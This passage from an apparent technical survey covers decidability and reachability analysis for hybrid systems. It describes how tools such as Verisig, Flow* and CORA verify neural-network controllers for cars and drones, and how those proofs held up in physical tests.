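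A year later, Henzinger and Raskin showed in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* that fuzziness alone does not make undecidable problems decidable. They replaced single runs with "tubes". A tube around a run contains every sequence that has the same events in the same order, with each event shifted in time by at most some positive amount. A location is robustly reachable if the automaton accepts a whole tube of sequences that lead to it. They also considered automata whose intervals are all open, so no guard can require an exact value.

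Their encoding stores a count as a range of delays. Two events follow a marker event, after delays *d*₁ and *d*₂, and for a count of 0 both delays lie between 1/2 and 1. To add 1, both new delays must lie strictly between *d*₁/2 and *d*₂/2. After delays of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the next two can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4. Small shifts in timing don't change the count, because a count of *n* always corresponds to delays between 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and 1/2ⁿ. Reachability therefore remains undecidable for rectangular automata, both with tubes and with open intervals.

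The argument works because the tolerance can be as small as a run requires. A computation with large counts needs very narrow ranges, but any computation that halts has some positive tolerance. Henzinger and Raskin distinguish this kind of tolerance from discretization, which fixes the precision in advance and often makes problems decidable. They have refuted the idea that infinite precision is what causes undecidability, but their model does not use known error bounds, such as an engineer's knowledge that a sensor can be off by 0.01.

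### Fixing the tolerance in advance

*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm that gives one of two answers, based on a tolerance δ > 0 chosen by the user. "Safe" means that the original system cannot reach a bad state within set limits. "δ-unsafe" means that it could if its conditions were slightly looser, with every *t* ≥ 0 replaced by *t* ≥ −δ and every *t* > 0 by *t* > −δ. These conditions include the equations of motion and the definition of the bad states.

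Both answers can be correct at once. For the thermostat that switches off at 3 degrees, with δ = 0.01, the algorithm must answer "safe" if temperatures above 3.1 are bad, because the looser version overshoots 3 degrees by a few hundredths at most. If temperatures above 3 are bad, the original is safe but the looser version is not, so the algorithm may give either answer. The problem becomes decidable because the algorithm never has to settle such borderline cases exactly.

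The theorem has several conditions:

- The variables stay within a bounded range.
- The user limits the number of jumps and the time between them.
- A computer can approximate all the functions involved to any accuracy. This covers polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the solutions of most differential equations that engineers use.
- If a location allows several curves from the same starting point, then at any given moment either all of them satisfy the invariant or none does.

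"Safe" is therefore exact but doesn't cover what happens after the last permitted jump. For linear hybrid automata, limiting the number of jumps would make reachability decidable without any tolerance, since forward search then needs only finitely many rounds. (Gao and colleagues say that bounded reachability is undecidable even for simple hybrid automata, but that is not true of this case.) The tolerance makes it possible to handle curved motion, including the thermostat's exponentials.

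For systems with differential equations the problem is typically PSPACE-complete, and the running time can grow exponentially as δ shrinks. Gao and colleagues' tool, dReach, took 135 seconds to analyze a heart model with eight modes over 23 jumps at δ = 0.001. But it did not finish in a reasonable time on a system of three equations with quadratic terms, which another tool handled efficiently.

### Finite abstractions and recent results

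Some systems with curved motion are decidable without any tolerance. The survey *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, Henzinger, Lafferriere and Pappas, 2000) describes two ways to reduce a hybrid system to a finite one with the same temporal-logic properties. The first requires simple continuous motion, as in timed and rectangular automata, and the second simple jumps.

The second approach leads to the o-minimal systems described in *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry, 2000). The curves and conditions in these systems must be definable in a theory where every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Exponential curves qualify, but an endless sine wave does not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. Each jump must also give all variables new values that do not depend on the old ones.

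Lafferriere and colleagues proved that these systems always have a finite bisimulation, the kind of division into regions that the minimization procedure searches for. An algorithm can construct the regions if the underlying theory is decidable, as it is for arithmetic with real polynomials. These systems must again follow a strict rule about resets, which the thermostat breaks because the temperature stays the same when the heater switches.

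Undecidability still limits new tools. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a program that monitors a running system and corrects its actions before they violate a requirement. The program has to solve reachability problems while the system runs, so the method covers only decidable classes: timed automata, initialized rectangular automata, and a more recent class in which time is limited and no variable switches between increasing and decreasing.

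Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, extended what can be proved about systems with polynomial differential equations. Their logic allows only strict inequalities in claims and only non-strict ones in assumptions. A controller can therefore test whether *x* is within 0.1 of *v*, but not whether *x* equals *v*. If such a system can reach a target, it can also reach a point inside the target with some margin on every side. A step-by-step approximation with small enough steps then reaches the target too, and a proof can track its error. Every true reachability claim in the logic therefore has a proof, with no limit on time or jumps and no δ to choose.

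A systematic search for such proofs is a semidecision procedure for this robust kind of reachability. Abou El Wafa and Platzer had to exclude safety claims about systems that can repeat a loop any number of times. Such claims can express that an equation has no whole-number solution, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

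## From constant rates to neural network controllers

HyTech requires constant rates, but most physical systems follow differential equations whose solutions are curves. Later tools still use hybrid automata but no longer compute exact polyhedra. They divide time into short steps and compute, for each step, a set that contains every state the system can be in during that step. This chain of sets is called a flowpipe. If no set in the chain contains a bad state, the system is safe up to the user's chosen time limit.

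When the thermostat's heater is off, the temperature follows d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. If it starts anywhere from 2 to 3 degrees and the tool uses steps of 0.1 minutes, the first set runs from 2e⁻⁰·¹, or about 1.81 degrees, up to 3. The temperature is between 1.81 and 2.71 degrees when that step ends, so the second set runs from 1.64 to 2.71. When a set meets a guard, the tool takes the part that satisfies the guard and continues from there in the new location.

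With several variables, the shape of the stored sets affects how accurate the analysis is. Suppose the state of a two-variable system rotates around the origin and the tool stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A square that has turned by 45 degrees needs a box of twice its area. If the tool draws a new box after every such turn, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set after ten turns. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and much of the work on flowpipes is about finding shapes that reduce it.

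SpaceEx, which Goran Frehse and colleagues presented in 2011, computes flowpipes for linear differential equations. Flow\*, which Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan presented in 2013, handles nonlinear ones with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds its error. For example, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) stays within 0.019 of 0.5 + *x*/4 for all *x* between −1 and 1, so that polynomial and the interval from −0.019 to 0.019 form a Taylor model of it. The polynomial records how a result depends on *x*. A tool that stores only the range of *x*, say 0 to 1, computes *x* − *x* as anything from −1 to 1, whereas a tool that uses polynomials gets 0.

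### A neural network as a hybrid automaton

Many newer controllers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset and applies a fixed curve called an activation function. By 2018, programs could already prove that a network's outputs stay within a given range for all inputs in a given range. But such a proof does not show that a car steered by the network stays on the road, because each steering command changes what the car's sensors measure next.

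In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer, Alur and two colleagues, all at the University of Pennsylvania, found a way to analyse the closed loop with existing tools. They describe it as the first work to verify closed-loop systems with neural network controllers, though two other methods appeared at the 2019 conference where they presented it.

Their method relies on a property of the sigmoid, the activation function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its slope at any point is σ(*x*)(1 − σ(*x*)). Now define *g*(*t*) = σ(*tx*) for a fixed input *x*. This function satisfies

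d*g*/d*t* = *x* · *g* · (1 − *g*), with *g*(0) = 0.5

and at *t* = 1 it equals σ(*x*). Solving a quadratic differential equation for one unit of time therefore computes the neuron's output.

One neuron in the paper's small example has weights 0.3 and 0.2 and offset 0.1. If its inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The variable *g* starts at 0.5 and initially grows at rate 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. It reaches 0.611 at *t* = 0.5 and 0.711, the value of σ(0.9), at *t* = 1.

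The network becomes a hybrid automaton with one location per layer, plus one at the start. Each neuron has two variables, one for *g* and one for the weighted sum, which stays constant within a location. The automaton must jump when its clock reaches 1. The jump computes the next layer's sums from the current values of *g*, then resets every *g* to 0.5 and the clock to 0. The final layer usually has no sigmoid, so the last jump just computes the output.

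The example network's second neuron has weights 0.1 and 0.5 and offset 0.2. The network's output is 3 times the first neuron's output plus 5 times the second's. If the first input ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, the network's output lies between 5.69 and 6.49. All the weights are positive, so the extremes occur at the smallest and largest inputs and can be checked by hand. In larger networks with weights of both signs, a flowpipe tool has to find the range.

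Composition then joins this automaton to the one for the plant, the physical system under control. Time in the network's locations is artificial, so the plant's state must stay constant until the output is ready. The translation is exact, and any error comes from the flowpipe. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow\* because it could handle a few hundred variables, while dReach managed only a few dozen in their trials. Their method also works for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose slope is 1 − tanh², but not directly for ReLU, a popular activation function that is 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

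### What is decidable about a network

Ivanov and colleagues also studied sigmoid networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the final sum). They proved that an algorithm can always determine whether such a network's outputs satisfy a given condition, provided that each input lies in an interval and certain numbers are rational. The proof replaces each input *y* with a new variable of the form e⁻ʸ, suitably scaled. This turns the exponentials into powers of the new variables, so the condition contains only polynomials and a long-known algorithm can decide it.

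The theorem requires the weights, and e raised to each hidden neuron's offset, to be rational. An offset of 0.1 doesn't qualify because e⁰·¹ is irrational, but an offset of ln 1.105, which is about 0.0998, does. A tiny change to the network is therefore enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

The substitution fails for deeper networks, which contain nested exponentials. Reachability for these networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about the exponential function, is true. The conjecture was unproved when the paper appeared, but deciding reachability up to a tolerance δ does not depend on it. All these results concern the network alone. When the network is connected to a plant for an unlimited time, reachability is undecidable, as it is for hybrid automata in general.

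### Mountain Car and the quadrotor

The first experiment used Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to collect a high reward. A car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, earns 100 for reaching the top and loses a little for each use of the engine. The usual test requires an average reward of 90 over 100 random attempts. Ivanov and colleagues instead tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position.

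Their network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They divided the starting positions into 13 ranges because the network behaves very differently across them, which would make a single flowpipe too wide. Verisig verified 12 of the ranges, taking 465 to 1,424 seconds for each and about three hours in total. It also proved that the car needs at most 112 steps. It failed on the range from −0.6 to −0.59, where they then found a real counterexample in which the car starts at −0.6 and earns only 88.

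The second experiment concerned a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that follows a planned path between obstacles. The network chose one of eight control actions at each of 30 steps, and the drone had to stay within 0.32 metres of the plan along each axis. Verisig proved this for all 16 ranges of starting positions. Each proof took between 647 and 3,534 seconds, for a total of seven and a half hours. This was slower than Mountain Car mainly because the network picks from a fixed set of actions, and whenever a set of states allows two different actions, the tool has to follow both.

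Ivanov and colleagues also timed the analysis of networks without a plant, using two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. They compared Verisig with an optimization method that replaces each sigmoid with about 100 line segments. The optimization method was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig's running time grew linearly because each extra layer adds one location with the same kind of equation.

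### From one corner to any track

In both experiments the network received a few exact values, such as position and speed. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried a harder system, a small autonomous racing car that steers by LiDAR. Its LiDAR sensor sends out 1,081 laser rays and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits. The car drove at up to 2.4 metres per second into a right-angled turn in a hallway. For 7 seconds, with ten steering commands a second, it had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

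The 20-centimetre range of starting positions had to be cut into slices of 0.5 or even 0.2 centimetres. Verisig verified seven of the twelve controllers that used 21 rays. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 slices for one controller, at an average of 3.3 hours per slice, and had not finished the other two after 24 hours. It verified nothing with 61 rays.

The network accounted for only about a tenth of the running time. Most of the difficulty lay in the sensor model. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each case separately. Rays almost parallel to a wall also cause difficulty, because turning a ray from 80 to 81 degrees away from the perpendicular lengthens it by 11 per cent.

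Verisig originally solved a differential equation for every neuron, but Alur's group later replaced this approach by computing a Taylor model of each sigmoid directly. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) added two techniques to slow the growth of the error intervals. Preconditioning rotates a set to line up with the axes before the tool puts a box around it. Shrink wrapping replaces a polynomial and its error interval with a slightly larger set that has no error interval, so later steps can treat it entirely as a polynomial.

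Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of 17 test cases, compared with 11 for the earlier version. On a slice of the racing-car problem with 21 rays, the time fell from 14.5 hours to 57 minutes with 40 processor cores. With a single core it took 61 minutes, so nearly all of the gain came from the better approximation.

A proof for one corner says nothing about the next one, and a flowpipe for a whole lap would become uselessly wide. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, got around this by using a hybrid automaton to divide up the task. Its locations are five kinds of track segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. They trained a separate network for each kind and gave each an entry region and an exit region. Two facts then have to be proved:

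- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a bounded number of steps and without a crash.
- A car that leaves any segment through its exit region is inside the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

By induction, the car then completes tracks of any length built from these segments. Another network has to infer which segment the car is in from the LiDAR readings. It can be wrong, because a sharp turn looks like a straight hallway until its corner comes within range. The proof therefore has to cover the complete controller, including this network's errors. Ivanov and colleagues completed the proof for all five kinds of segment on a simulated model of the car.

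### The competition

Developers of such tools compare them every year in a friendly competition at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four of the same tools on the same benchmarks. Verisig took part in earlier years but not in 2025 or 2026.

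Some benchmarks have several versions, which makes 23 problems in total. "Verified" means that the tool proved the requirement, "falsified" that it found a violation, and "unknown" that its sets were too coarse to decide. The reports list no timeouts. The 2026 results were as follows:

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | Longest successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 412 s |
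| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 825 s |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 33 s |

CORA's total includes a pole balanced on a cart, for which it used a smaller set of starting states, 40 per cent as wide in each of four dimensions and so under 3 per cent of the original volume. No tool verified the docking of a spacecraft, although simulations suggest that its controller is safe. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear requirement.

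The set of solved problems barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but JuliaReach became faster, with its time for a double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. A benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring shows the longer trend more clearly. For a sigmoid controller with three layers of 20 neurons, ReachNN\* took 13,402 seconds in the Verisig 2.0 comparison, and Verisig 2.0 took 83 seconds on one core. JuliaReach took 0.15 seconds in 2026 for the same starting and target sets, though on different hardware.

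Training can also make a controller easier to verify. In one benchmark, two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states at a time.

These networks are still small. Sasaki and colleagues report that none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and that the most inputs any takes is 12. A camera image, by comparison, has many thousands of values. Tools that analyse a network without the plant can handle larger ones, but in a closed loop the errors from the network and the plant feed into each other at every step.

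### When the world departs from the model

A proof applies to the model, but the physical system may behave differently. Even a small change to the model can reverse the result. In the competition, immrax models controllers as updating continuously, whereas the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum with controller updates every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, but immrax found a violation when the same controller updated continuously.

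The racing car provided a test in the physical world. Ivanov and colleagues tested each of the twelve controllers with 21 rays in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Some surfaces there reflected the laser, and a reflected ray reads as though there were no obstacle. They therefore covered most of these surfaces for the first ten runs of each controller, and then did ten more in the unchanged hallway. Grouping the controllers by how finely Verisig had to slice the starting positions gives these totals:

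| Result of verification | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified in 0.5 cm slices | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified only in 0.2 cm slices | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One controller that Verisig had proved safe crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The proof was valid, but it assumed a sensor without reflections. Ivanov and colleagues say that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. Their figures do not really support this, because the unverified controllers were just as safe with the surfaces covered, at about 90 per cent.

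The width of the slices looks more informative. A controller that needs very thin slices reacts strongly to small changes in its input, and the two such controllers did worst when rays went missing. But they were also trained with a different algorithm from the five in the first row, which may explain the difference. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but they could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

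Errors can also come from a mismatch between a specification and the simulator used for training. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a neural network that drives a car on a highway. They used a theorem prover instead of flowpipes, and proved that a car in a single lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. The proof allows reaction time and braking force to vary. When they connected the proof to the simulator, they found that the simulator did not match its specification. They tried to repair the mismatch but still found numerous counterexamples, which point to faults in the training environment.

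When a sensor can't be modelled exactly, a statistical bound on its error can replace the exact model. An engineer measures the sensor's errors on recorded data and chooses a bound that a new error has a known probability of staying within. The flowpipe then allows for every error up to that bound. The guarantee for the closed loop also becomes a probability, and it weakens with every reading. The racing car takes 70 readings in 7 seconds. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 7 per cent. If each has a 1 in 20 chance, the total from the same calculation exceeds 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

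Such a bound holds only if the recorded data resemble the place where the system will operate, so a bound based on data from the covered hallway would not have applied in the uncovered one. The method also handles reflections poorly, because a reflected ray can be wrong by several metres, and a bound wide enough to include that error leaves the verifier with almost no information about where the wall is.
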